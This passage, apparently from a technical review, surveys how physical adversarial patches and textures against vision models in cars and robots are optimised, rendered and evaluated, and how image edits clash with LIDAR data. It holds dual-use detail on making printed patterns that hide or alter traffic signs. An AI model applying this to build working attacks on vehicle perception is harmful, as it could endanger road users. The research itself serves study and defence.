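$$z = \mathrm{clip}(mx + a,\ 0,\ 1)$$

Suppose the red value of one pixel is 0.6 on the original object and 0.8 on the adversarial one. In dim light, with $m = 0.5$ and $a = 0.1$, the camera records 0.4 and 0.5, so the difference halves to 0.1. Camera noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is now as large as the alteration, so the attack cannot rely on any single pixel, and the optimisation has to spread the alteration over many.

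In bright light, with $m = 1.5$ and $a = 0.1$, the values become 1.0 and 1.3, and clipping reduces the second to 1.0, which erases the alteration. The gradient for the altered pixel is also zero, because a small change to 0.8 would still give 1.0 after clipping. Clipping is common with the original ranges. Even without an offset, a value of 0.8 is clipped whenever the multiplier exceeds 1.25, which happens in half of all draws.

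Papers from 2026 still use this kind of model. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) combines a random brightness factor with Gaussian noise, geometric changes and clipping. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) writes a brightness change as $kx$, a contrast change as $kx + q$ and a gamma change as $x^r$. Gamma changes the middle tones but not pure black or white. With $r = 1.2$, for example, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.44. The telesurgery paper finds $k$, $q$ and $r$ by a least-squares fit between a clean image and its attacked version. A tester could apply the same fit to a digital pattern and photographs of its print to measure the parameter ranges instead of guessing them.

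The model's main weakness is that it uses the same $m$ and $a$ for every pixel. If a tree's shadow covers half a sign, one half may need $m = 0.4$ and the other $m = 1$, with a sharp edge between them. A glossy surface can reflect a lamp into the camera, which turns part of the pattern white whatever its colour, and the white spot moves when the camera does.

Some newer work calculates these effects in three dimensions. *R-PGA* (2026) separates a surface's own colour from the light falling on it, then computes how much light arrives directly, how much is reflected and whether any is blocked. *MotionPatch* (2026) projects the light in a reconstructed driving scene into 3D and uses it to relight patches on pedestrians.

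Changing the lighting only on the patch introduces another error, because the background should change too. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) pastes the patch first and then applies simulated rain, snow or fog to the whole picture. This keeps the patch and background consistent, but the fog is made of translucent white circles and doesn't thicken with distance as real fog does.

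No lighting model accounts for objects in front of the pattern. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how covering part of a patch affects attacks that make a robot arm pick up the wrong object. In simulation, with 10% of the patch's area covered, the attack on one robot model succeeded in 44.4% of trials when the cover was at the edge and 2.8% when it was in the centre. Covering 25% in either place reduced success to zero. Huang and colleagues suggest adding random covers to the transformations used in the optimisation.

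### Perspective and printing colour

A flat pattern seen at an angle changes shape in a way that software can calculate exactly. The calculation is called a planar homography. It uses a 3 × 3 matrix $H$ to send each point $(u, v)$ of the pattern to a point $(x, y)$ in the picture:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \\ w \end{pmatrix} = H \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (x, y) = \left(\frac{a}{w}, \frac{b}{w}\right)$$

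Dividing by $w$ makes distant things smaller, as in the formula that projects LIDAR points into an image. For example, if the rows of $H$ are $(1, 0, 0)$, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0, 1)$, the left edge of a unit square, where $w = 1$, keeps its length of 1, while the right edge, where $w = 1.5$, shrinks to 0.67. The square's vertical midline lands at $x = 0.4$, so the nearer half is 0.4 wide and the further half is only 0.27 wide.

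Multiplying $H$ by a nonzero constant does not change the mapping, so $H$ has eight free parameters, which the positions of four corners determine. Once $H$ is fixed, gradients pass back through it as they do through the matrix $M$ for a textured object.

Cools and colleagues imitate a change of viewpoint with a shear, which is cruder than a homography. A shear keeps parallel edges parallel and the two halves of the pattern equally wide, so it is a fair approximation only when the pattern is small compared with its distance from the camera. A homography applies only to flat surfaces, so the clothing patches also need simulated creases, and curved objects need a mesh.

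Huang and colleagues correct a patch's colours, then use a homography to place it on a table top in the robot's camera image. To learn the colour correction, they printed a board of known colours, photographed it, and trained a small neural network to convert each digital colour into the colour the camera recorded. The network has three inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units each, and three outputs, so it has fewer than 400 adjustable weights. They pass the patch through this network during optimisation so that the attack is optimised for the colours the camera is likely to record.

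Athalye and colleagues dealt with the same problem by sampling a wide range of colour errors. This suits errors that vary from one print to the next, which they observed with their 3D printer. If an error repeats, such as a printer always making red 20% too dark, a tester can correct for it once through calibration, then sample only the remaining variation. But a calibration describes only one printer, camera and kind of light, and it can't reproduce a shadow either, because it treats every pixel alike.

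A third approach penalises colours that a printer can't produce. *AdvScene* found that changing the strength of this penalty made little difference to the attack's success. That comparison used rendered patches, so it couldn't have shown the penalty's main benefit, which is to reduce colour distortion from printing.

### Pasted, colour-corrected and rendered patches

All these models must be accurate enough for the attack to work in the physical world. In *Talk Proposal*, Cornelius, Martin and colleagues (2019) described developing ShapeShifter, their EOT-based attack on object detectors. They called the process straightforward if one knows how to model the real transformations accurately, but more often they faced a "non-trivial amount of iteration between crafting, fabricating, and testing".

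To shorten that cycle, they used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. When they transferred an existing adversarial T-shirt pattern onto a simulated pedestrian, it fooled the detector only from a limited set of camera positions. A pattern optimised inside CARLA also fooled the detector at a greater distance.

Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, compared three ways of putting a patch into a CARLA street scene:

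- **Pasted.** Software copies the pattern straight into the finished image. In their example the patch stands in a shady part of the pavement but has no shadow on it.
- **Pasted with colour correction.** The simulator first renders a plain green patch. Software works out how the scene changed the green, then applies a matching correction to the adversarial pattern before pasting it. The patch blends in better, but visible flaws remain, and the method can't wrap a pattern around a 3D object.
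- **Rendered.** The simulator applies the pattern to a surface as a texture and draws it with everything else. Shadows, lighting and reflections then affect the patch as they affect its surroundings.

Liu and colleagues made this comparison with pictures and left large-scale measurements of attack success to future work. *AdvScene* provides some. It compared photographs of printed patches in seven scenes with two predictions for the same camera positions. One came from reshaping the patch for each view and pasting it over a rendering of the clean scene. The other came from attaching the patch to a surface in a 3D reconstruction and rendering both together. Some of the attack success rates were:

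| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | Pasted | Attached and rendered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1 to 3 m | over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
| All views | all | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The pasted version was badly wrong for close views from the side. *AdvScene* attributes this to the paste keeping a front-facing look that a real patch loses at a steep angle. That can't be the whole explanation, because at 1 to 3 metres the real patch worked well at equally steep angles. Rendering was more accurate in most cases up to 3 metres, but further away it overestimated success by more than pasting underestimated it. Overestimates in some views cancel underestimates in others, so the overall averages hide these errors. To validate a simulation,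 testers should therefore compare it with photographs separately for each range of distance and angle.

### Exact distortions with an approximate gradient

Realistic rendering creates a problem for EOT. CARLA draws its scenes with a game engine that provides no gradients, and neither does a real printer or camera. The usual solution is to optimise against a simpler, differentiable model and hope that it is close enough. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* uses the real distortion to compute the loss and simplifies only the gradient. Write $d(x')$ for the picture that results when someone prints and photographs the image $x'$. The method replaces it with

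$$\tilde{d}(x') = x' + \mathrm{sg}\big[d(x') - x'\big]$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$ ("stop gradient") tells the software to treat the term in brackets as a constant. If a pixel value of 0.8 comes out as 0.6 in the photograph, the bracket equals −0.2 and the formula gives exactly 0.6. When the software computes the gradient, the constant drops out, so the calculation assumes that raising the digital value by 0.01 also raises the photographed value by 0.01.

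The true increase may be only 0.007. For attacks that use only the sign of the gradient, such as projected gradient descent, this doesn't matter as long as the photograph gets brighter when the digital pixel does. This technique is called a straight-through estimator, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used it to break defences that contained non-differentiable filters.

In the six-image print test, the classifier identified five images correctly before any attack. With changes of at most 4/255 per pixel, ordinary projected gradient descent left three of the six correct after printing, and the straight-through version left none. At 2/255, they left three and two correct, respectively. The straight-through version is more laborious because each step of the optimisation needs a new print and a new photograph, and the whole experiment took 113 printouts.

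For a patch in a larger scene, the image $x'$ no longer lines up with the camera picture. The method therefore uses a simple differentiable rendering $r(x')$, which only places the patch in the right position and perspective:

$$\tilde{c}(x') = r(x') + \mathrm{sg}\big[c(x') - r(x')\big]$$

Here $c(x')$ is the full CARLA picture, with its lighting, materials and surrounding objects. The loss depends on the full picture, but the gradient passes only through the simple one.

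Tests on 20 CARLA scenes used AP50, an average-precision score that counts a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of their combined area. The detector scored about 44% without an attack. A patch with no limit on its colours, optimised without CARLA's exact rendering, lowered this only to 38.73%, while the straight-through version lowered it to 0.00%. The score still fell to 4.22% when each pixel of an ordinary picture could change by no more than 8/255. A weak result from a patch optimised on pasted images may therefore reflect the crude image model rather than a robust detector.

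The approximation depends on alignment, because cropping a photograph one pixel too far to the left sends each gradient to a neighbouring pixel. Some of the crops in the print experiment were visibly imperfect. The method alone doesn't make an attack robust to new viewpoints or weather. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* proposes combining it with EOT to achieve this, which would require an exact rendering or a new photograph for every sampled view.

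## Testing whether the robustness holds in the physical world

An adversarial object can fool a model under every transformation that EOT sampled and still fail in front of a real camera, because the simulated printing, light and perspective are approximate. Testers therefore photograph the finished object, or render it more realistically than the optimisation did, and count how often the model gets it wrong. The count depends on what they treat as a success, which views they include and what they compare the result with.

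### Adversariality and unaltered controls

Athalye and colleagues scored their examples by adversariality, the share of views in which the classifier outputs the class the attacker chose:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[C(t(x'), y_{adv})\big]$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the classifier gives the transformed example $t(x')$ the attacker's class $y_{adv}$, and 0 otherwise. A tester estimates this average from held-out views, meaning transformations that weren't used to make the example or to choose it from several candidates, because an example may do better on views that were used.

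Adversariality is stricter than an error rate because it counts only the attacker's class, not every wrong class. If a classifier gives an object the attacker's class in 60 photographs out of 100, another wrong class in 30 and the correct class in 10, adversariality is 60% and the error rate is 90%. Adversariality also has a much lower baseline. In the simulated tests by Athalye and colleagues, the classifier mislabelled about 30% of views of the unaltered images and objects, but gave the attacker's class to only 0.01%. Almost all the adversariality therefore came from the attack, while an error rate would include many mistakes unrelated to it.

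Some attacks are meant only to make a detector miss an object. To judge these, a tester also has to photograph the unaltered object from the same positions. Suppose a detector finds an unaltered sign in 80 views out of 100. With a patch on the sign, it misses the sign in 60 of those 80 views and in all of the other 20, so the raw miss rate is 80%. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) counts only the views in which the detector finds the unaltered sign, which gives an attack success rate of 60/80, or 75%. *AdvScene* subtracts the unaltered sign's 20% miss rate from the patched sign's 80%, which gives an "attack gain" of 60 percentage points. Rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers used the same formula.

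Any patch, adversarial or not, covers part of the object and may cause errors for that reason alone. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, controlled for this in their digital tests. On one set of photographs, the detectors' mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1, averaged 0.28 with the adversarial patch, 0.50 with a plain white patch and 0.56 with random noise. The attack therefore appears to lower the score by 0.22 or 0.28, depending on the control. For printed patches, the paper includes sample photographs and reports high success rates but gives no figures, so readers can't tell how often the patches failed.

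### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT in simulation. They took 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and picked a random target class for each. They tested every resulting adversarial example on 1,000 random transformations. They also made textures for ten 3D models, including a barrel, a dog and a taxi, using 20 random target classes per model, and tested the 200 textures in 100 random poses.

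*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* tested a 3D-printed turtle designed to make the classifier output "rifle" and a 3D-printed baseball designed to make it output "espresso". The test used 100 photographs of each object.

| Test | Attacker's class | Another wrong class | Correct class | Unaltered version correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 70.0% |
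| 200 textured 3D models, simulated | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% | 68.8% |
| Printed turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% | 100% |
| Printed baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% | 100% |

Some of the 3D models' textures failed much more often than the average suggests. Adversariality had a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points across the 200 textures, compared with 4.4 across the flat images. The selection threshold was 90% on held-out poses, so for some pairs of object and target, probably none of the four penalty strengths worked well.

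Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target class. After "rifle", the turtle's most common labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the classifier often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". The textures were still pushing the classifier towards the target, even when it ranked another class first.

The photographers walked round the objects and moved the camera up and down, so Athalye and colleagues avoided calling the viewpoints random. With 100 random views, the turtle's 82% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and the baseball's 59% about 10. These margins don't apply to hand-picked views, because nobody knows how likely each angle was to be included. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing camera positions at random, or by fixing a grid of distances and angles in advance, and then reporting every photograph.

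The two printed objects proved that robust physical adversarial examples exist, which researchers had doubted in 2017. But two objects are little evidence of how much robustness an attack usually loses in printing. The paper gives no simulated scores for their textures, so it doesn't show the loss even for these two.

### Where a patch stops working as the camera moves

Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, measured how a patch's success depends on its angle to the camera. They optimised patches for 15 target classes, inserted them into photographs in correct perspective, and turned them sideways in steps of 3 degrees. Their score, mean attack success over transformations (mAST), averages over angles and target classes:

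$$\mathrm{mAST} = \frac{\bar{S}_1 + \bar{S}_2 + \dots + \bar{S}_n}{n}, \qquad \bar{S}_k = \frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b S_k(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Here $S_k(\theta)$ is the success rate for target class $k$ at angle $\theta$, $\bar{S}_k$ is its average over the tested angles from $a$ to $b$, and $n$ is the number of target classes.

Patches optimised only for the head-on view scored 0.34 on the five easiest target classes. Sampling angles of up to 60 degrees to either side raised this to 0.52. For the five hardest classes, the same change raised the score only from 0.06 to 0.07. Whatever the sampled range, success fell steeply at about 60 degrees and was zero by 70 degrees in almost every case. Foreshortening is the likely cause, since a flat patch looks half as wide at 60 degrees as head-on, and about a third as wide at 70. Wider sampling helped much more with rotation within the picture plane, which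 doesn't shrink the patch. The score for the easiest classes rose from 0.08 without sampled rotations to 0.81 with the full circle.

An average like this doesn't show where a patch works. A score of 0.52 over a 180-degree range could mean perfect success within 47 degrees of head-on and none beyond, or inconsistent success over a wider range. *AdvScene* instead maps the camera positions from which a patch succeeds. For each reconstructed scene, it optimises one patch for a single starting view and renders 2,457 views, varying one property at a time, such as the camera's distance, height or zoom.

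In 59 scenes built around single objects, success was highest near the starting view and dropped sharply as the camera moved away. In 28 driving scenes, patches meant to hide traffic signs lost their effect sooner. The loss also depended on which way the camera moved, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side and moving the camera one way makes the sign more slanted. The same patch had different effective regions against two detectors, so a map of those regions for one detector may not hold for another.

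Since the patch and scene stay the same, any change in the attack's success must come from the view. But varying one property at a time leaves out combinations such as a distant, slanted view in poor light. *AdvScene* bases its main conclusions on distances within 3 metres because its renderings overestimate success beyond that, but a car has to recognise a sign from much further away.

### Synthetic signs and real street photographs

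*REAP* starts from real street photographs and simulates only the patch. Hingun and colleagues labelled 14,651 traffic signs in photographs from around the world. For each sign, they worked out the perspective from its outline and estimated a contrast multiplier and a brightness offset by comparing its colours with those of a standard picture of the same sign. They then drew the patch on the sign with the same perspective and lighting.

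They compared this with a simpler kind of test, common in earlier work, which pastes one standard drawing of each sign onto random backgrounds at a tilt of up to 15 degrees. The table shows white-box attack success rates on signs grouped into 11 shapes and sizes. The small patch was 10 by 10 inches, and the large version was two patches of 10 by 20 inches.

| Detector | Small patch, drawn signs | Small patch, real signs | Large patches, drawn signs | Large patches, real signs |
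|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The simpler test overestimated success every time, especially for small patches. It also poorly predicted which types of sign were most vulnerable.

Lighting explains much of the gap. When Hingun and colleagues drew the finished patch into the test photographs without the lighting correction, it often looked too bright for its surroundings, and success rose by 23 percentage points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the perspective had a smaller effect. This doesn't contradict *AdvScene*, where geometric changes mattered most, because *AdvScene* tested changes made while optimising a patch and didn't vary the light.

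Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be a smaller threat than researchers had believed. Their results support this for small patches, but large ones, close to the size used in earlier studies, still succeeded on more than 80% of the signs that the detectors could otherwise recognise. A stronger attack might do better, since theirs optimised each patch on only 50 photographs. However, training a detector on patched signs made the attack considerably less effective, cutting the small patch's success rate against Faster R-CNN from 39.2% to 5.1%.

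To check their rendering, they photographed 44 pairs of real signs, with and without a printed patch. They compared the position and colours of each real patch with the rendered version. The rendering looked fairly accurate, but they didn't compare how often the real and rendered patches fooled a detector.

### Screens, cardboard cut-outs and real objects

Photographs of real patches avoid rendering errors, but small differences in placement or pose can make two patches hard to compare. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) solved this by displaying patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, so that every patch could appear in the same place. They filmed the cut-outs under controlled lighting from 2 to 9 metres away, at up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down.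 They used a blank screen and a random-noise patch as controls.

The patches generally became less effective with distance, but with large jumps at some distances. The detector also became less confident about the control cut-outs, which had no adversarial patch, as the camera moved away. Without these controls, part of that decline would have been attributed to the patches. Some patches still worked at the steepest angles tested, which fits Lennon and colleagues' finding that effectiveness drops sharply closer to 60 degrees.

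A screen gives off its own light, and the laboratory lighting stayed constant, so this set-up can't measure how a printed patch performs in sun or shade. In less controlled trials with real people, Bagley and colleagues found that even the better patches were sensitive to lighting, pose and position, but they couldn't match the scenes closely enough to measure each effect.

They also tested the patches on detectors they had not used in the optimisation. On digital images, the patches transferred well to some of these detectors and poorly to others. In the physical tests, transfer was so weak that they left the results out of the paper. If other researchers do the same, published success rates will make black-box physical attacks look more reliable than they are.

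The gap was smaller in other physical tests. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) optimised textures for a cube and a cylinder to mislead a robot's control model, while varying the simulated lighting. The real objects were only slightly less effective than the simulated ones and kept working in dim, bright and changing light. However, two experimental set-ups cover far fewer conditions than a public road.

### Do these attacks work on whole cars?

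Most of these tests measure the output of a single model. A car combines many such outputs over time before it acts, and researchers disagree about how much this reduces an attack's effect.

In 2019, Morgulis and colleagues drove a production car around a test track in the Negev desert, past speed-limit signs altered to look like other limits. They had designed the signs to fool their own classifier, without access to the car's software. About 40% of the signs fooled the car's recognition system, and these worked on almost every lap, at speeds of 30 to 70 km/h and in changing daylight.

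That 40% comes from a heavily selected group of signs. The team first showed about 1,500 candidates on a television to a second classifier, kept roughly 100 that fooled it in more than 90% of the usable views, and chose by hand which ones to print. The figure also depends on their counting a sign as successful if the recognition system froze for about a minute, but as a failure if the system didn't react at all. A tester concerned about missed signs would count no reaction as a success for the attacker.

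Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, had much less success with a wider range of cars. They tested three published attacks that hide stop signs or 25 mph signs from the recognition system. They had to recreate the attacks because the original code wasn't public, but their versions came close to or exceeded the published success rates on research models. They built each attack against two research detectors and tried it on four recent car models from leading brands.

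The test covered 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. The team drove past each sign three times, at 5 mph on a sunny car-park roof. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in two, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models the attacks hadn't been built against. Both successful combinations hid a stop sign from the same car model, so that product had a serious weakness even though most didn't.

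Three runs are weak evidence about any one combination. An attack that works 60% of the time will still fail all three runs about once in every 16 sets of three. Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that a significance test would add nothing because the results are uniform, but this calculation doesn't require any variation in the data. Their overall conclusion is much better supported, because 28 complete failures would be extremely unlikely if these attacks typically worked half the time.

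The two car studies are compatible. Morgulis and colleagues showed that someone who can screen many candidate signs may find some that reliably fool a particular car. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed that published attacks rarely work on a typical car without such screening. The teams also tested different effects. One changed the speed limit that the car read, and the other hid the sign from the car.

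### Memory, tracking and braking

Wang, Xie and colleagues attribute part of the low success rate to the way cars store signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove on. Three of the four car models kept the sign in memory until they had passed its location. Because a single brief detection stores the sign in these cars, an attack that hides a sign must work during the whole approach, while one that makes a false sign appear only has to work once.

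Suppose the approach consists of $m$ stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack works in stretch $j$ with probability $f_j$. If the stretches are independent, then

$$P(\text{hidden}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P(\text{false sign}) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m} (1 - f_j)$$

If an attack has an independent 80% chance of success in each of five stretches of an approach, it hides a real sign on only 33% of approaches, because it must succeed in all five, but produces a false one on more than 99.9%, because one success is enough. Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a version of the calculation for hiding a sign to three published white-box attacks on stop signs. The attacks' average success rates of 57%, 87% and 48% per frame translated to 7%, 45% and 5% per approach.

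These figures may be too low, because the stretches are unlikely to be independent. If an attack that works in one stretch tends to work in the next, it will hide the sign more often than the product implies. Memory also can't fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars, because the one model that didn't store signs resisted every attack, and the model that failed to detect altered stop signs did store them.

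Several of the same researchers had already studied the effects of tracking and braking. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed stop signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. They then simulated a car whose detector missed signs at the same rates. The attacks had average success rates of 5% to 71% per frame, depending on the attack and detector. Yet the car never drove past the stop line in ten runs at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

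The attacks were often weakest at the distances where a car would need to start braking. One detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, and a car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake. The tracking software had therefore registered the sign before the car had to stop. This supports Lu and colleagues' 2017 argument that a car can overcome occasional errors because it photographs a sign many times.

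But tracking didn't protect the car against every attack. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that earlier attacks had sampled sign sizes in proportions that don't match a car's real approach to a sign, and had ignored how a car brakes. When they corrected both, the rate of stop-sign violations rose by around 70 percentage points. The earlier attacks had failed partly because they used a poor transformation distribution.

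The simulation may also have overstated how well tracking works, because it dropped detections at random, independently in each frame. With a 60% miss rate, ten misses in a row would then happen only about 0.6% of the time. In real video, neighbouring frames look alike, so a detector that misses a sign in one frame will often miss it in the next, and tracking software has more trouble bridging a long run of misses.

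## Why transforming the image leaves the LIDAR data inconsistent

Nearly all the attacks described so far target only a camera, so a tester can rotate, shrink or darken the image without considering other sensors. If a LIDAR also covers the scene, the point cloud has to be consistent with each edited image. For example, a sign that looks half as wide because it is further away should return fewer laser points, and from a greater distance. Software that edits only the image leaves the points unchanged, so the image and the point cloud no longer match.

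### The consistency condition

Write $s$ for the scene, meaning the shape, material and position of everything in it, the light, and the position of the sensors. Write $g$ for a physical change, such as turning an object or dimming a lamp, so that $gs$ is the scene afterwards. The functions $R_c$ and $R_l$ turn a scene into a camera image and a point cloud. An image transformation $t$ is consistent only if some physical change has the same effect on the picture:

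$$t(R_c(s)) = R_c(gs) \quad \text{for some } g$$

The LIDAR data that match the new picture are then $R_l(gs)$. Ordinary EOT transforms only the image, so the model receives the new picture $t(R_c(s))$ with the old point cloud $R_l(s)$. Cao and colleagues require the simulated image and point cloud of their adversarial objects to agree with each other and with the positions of the two sensors on the car, because one physical object causes the changes in both.

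Sometimes no suitable $g$ exists. A ball near the middle of an image looks round from every angle, but a shear of 0.7, the limit Cools and colleagues used for their clothing patches, turns its outline into an ellipse about twice as long as it is wide. A rigid ball can't produce that image however it moves, so the image has no correct point cloud.

Several different physical changes could often produce the same transformed image, so the image alone doesn't determine the correct point cloud. If an object looks smaller, it may be the same object further away or a smaller object in the same place. If the image is darker, the cause may be dusk, darker paint or a shorter exposure.

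Even a tester who knows $g$ exactly may not have the data to apply it. Suppose a LIDAR recorded a parked car from behind, so that nearly all its points lie on the boot and rear window. If the car turns by 90 degrees, the sensor should get points along the doors, but the recording has none there. The car also blocked the laser from reaching the road beyond it, so when the car turns, some beams should reach road that the sensor never measured. *AutoAlignV2* (2022), a method for training fusion detectors, gives hidden surfaces and changes of viewpoint as the main reasons why images and point clouds are hard to keep consistent.

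### Halving an object in the picture

A simple case shows how much the LIDAR data should change. A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels sits 0.5 metres directly below a LIDAR, and both face straight ahead. A flat object 1 metre square faces them from 10 metres away, with its centre level with the LIDAR. An object of width $S$ at distance $Z$ spans

$$w = \frac{fS}{Z} = \frac{1000 \times 1}{10} = 100 \text{ pixels}$$

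If software shrinks the object in the image from 100 pixels to 50 and its true size stays the same, it must now be 20 metres away instead of 10.

The LIDAR's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically. At 10 metres the object fills an angle of 5.7 degrees each way, so about 28.6 × 14.3, or 410, beams hit it. At 20 metres it fills 2.9 degrees, and only about 100 do. (This assumes that every beam that hits the object produces a return.)

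The half-metre between the sensors also shifts where a point appears in the image, by an amount that depends on its distance. A point $Z$ metres away and level with the LIDAR is 0.5 metres above the camera, so it appears $1000 \times 0.5 / Z$ pixels above the centre of the picture, which is 50 pixels at 10 metres and 25 pixels at 20 metres.

The table compares three scenes that would all give a 50-pixel picture with what the tester gets by shrinking the image alone.

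| Case | Width in picture | LIDAR distance | LIDAR returns | Gaps between points | Vertical offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 1 m object at 10 m | 100 px | 10 m | about 410 | 3.5 × 7 cm | 50 px |
| Same object at 20 m | 50 px | 20 m | about 100 | 7 × 14 cm | 25 px |
| 0.5 m object at 10 m | 50 px | 10 m | about 100 | 3.5 × 7 cm | 50 px |
| 2 m object at 40 m | 50 px | 40 m | about 100 | 14 × 28 cm | 12.5 px |
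| Only the image shrunk | 50 px | 10 m | about 410 | 3.5 × 7 cm | 50 px |

The object fills the same angle in all three possible scenes, so each has the same number of returns, but at different distances. Deleting three quarters of the recorded points would therefore not make the data consistent. The remaining points would still span a metre at 10 metres, and they would be twice as far apart as the beams would place them at that distance.

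The software also has to shrink the object towards the middle of the picture, so that its centre moves from 50 pixels above the middle to 25. If it shrinks the object about its own centre instead, the centre stays at 50 pixels. At 20 metres, that is 1 metre above the camera rather than 0.5, so the object has risen half a metre off the road.

If only the image is shrunk, the recorded points still project into the original square of 100 by 100 pixels, but the object now covers a quarter of that square, so about 300 of the 410 points land on background pixels. In an early-fusion system such as PointPainting, those points would be given the scores for road or buildings. The detector might then miss the object because its inputs contradict each other, whatever pattern is printed on the object. The object may also be unrealistically easy to find, because the LIDAR branch still receives 410 points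 from 10 metres away, while a real object at 20 metres would give it 100. Applying the same edit to an unaltered object would reveal some of the damage from contradictory inputs, but it wouldn't remove the extra points.

Moving an object farther away can be approximated reasonably well. *Pattern-Aware Data Augmentation for LiDAR 3D Object Detection* (Hu and Waslander, 2021) doubles an object's distance by keeping every other scan line, and every other point along each line, then moving the remaining points farther out. This keeps about a quarter of the points, as the example requires. Adding such objects to the training data raised a LIDAR detector's average precision for cars beyond 25 metres by more than 0.7 percent. The method doesn't work well for moving an object closer. At 5 metres the square object should return about 1,630 points, but the recording has only 410, so the rest would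 have to be guessed.

Stale LIDAR data can distort a test. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) inserted an adversarial traffic cone into recorded drives and tested BEVFusion, a camera-LIDAR detector that combines the latest LIDAR sweep with nine earlier ones. They counted the attack as successful if the detector's score for the cone fell below 0.3. Because the car was moving, each sweep came from a slightly different place. The same cone succeeded in 82.32% of cases when they recalculated its returns for each place, and in 58.56% when they copied the latest returns into the earlier sweeps.

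Putting the cone into only the latest sweep gave a success rate of 77.90%, which looks nearly right, but much of that apparent success came from the cone being harder to detect even before the attack. The detector's average score for an unaltered cone was only 0.33, compared with 0.44 for the full calculation.

### What each EOT transformation should do to the LIDAR

The usual EOT transformations differ greatly in what they require of the point cloud.

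| Change to the image | Physical equivalent | What the LIDAR should record |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation within the picture | Object rolls about the line of sight | New points along the edges, unless the outline is round |
| Scale | Different distance or size | Different distances or a different extent, and usually a different number of points |
| Shift | Object moves sideways or up | Returns in new directions, and a gap in a new part of the background |
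| Perspective | Object turns away from the sensors | A slanted surface, fewer points on it, and any newly visible sides |
| Brightness | Different light or exposure | Almost no change |
| Print colour | Different ink or paint | The same positions, possibly with different echo strengths |
| Camera noise, compression | None, as these arise in the camera or software | No change |

Rotating a square sign in the image leaves the LIDAR data inconsistent, because the beams would hit the rotated sign's edges in different places. A round sign doesn't have this problem, because its outline stays the same as it rolls. Rotating the recorded points by the same angle doesn't correct the data for a square sign, because it also tilts the scan lines. On a real sign facing the sensor, the scan lines stay roughly horizontal however far the sign rolls.

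Shifting an object by 100 pixels in the image corresponds to moving it sideways by 1 metre if it is 10 metres away, or by 2 metres if it is 20 metres away. Seen from the LIDAR, the nearer object moves by 5.7 degrees, or 28.6 beam spacings. Because this isn't a whole number, the beams hit slightly different spots on the object than before. Shifting the whole image corresponds roughly to turning the camera on its mount while the LIDAR stays still, which changes the calibration but not the scene.

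Perspective is harder because the picture gives only a weak clue to depth. If the 1-metre square turns 60 degrees about its vertical axis, its picture narrows to about 50 pixels and its LIDAR returns fall from about 410 to about 205. One edge is now 87 centimetres further away than the other, but in the picture the far edge is still about 96 pixels tall, compared with about 105 for the near edge. A shear keeps opposite edges equally long, so a sheared picture lacks even this small difference. It could show a flat sign slanting either way, and the correct point clouds for the two slants would be mirror images in depth.

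Changing the image's brightness causes far less trouble, because a LIDAR supplies its own light. Guesmi and Shafique (2024) note in *Navigating Threats*, a survey of physical attacks on LIDAR, that the sensor works by day and by night. A tester can therefore vary the daylight in the image and keep the recorded point cloud. But if the darkening represents fog or heavy rain, the recorded point cloud no longer matches the image, because droplets also scatter the laser.

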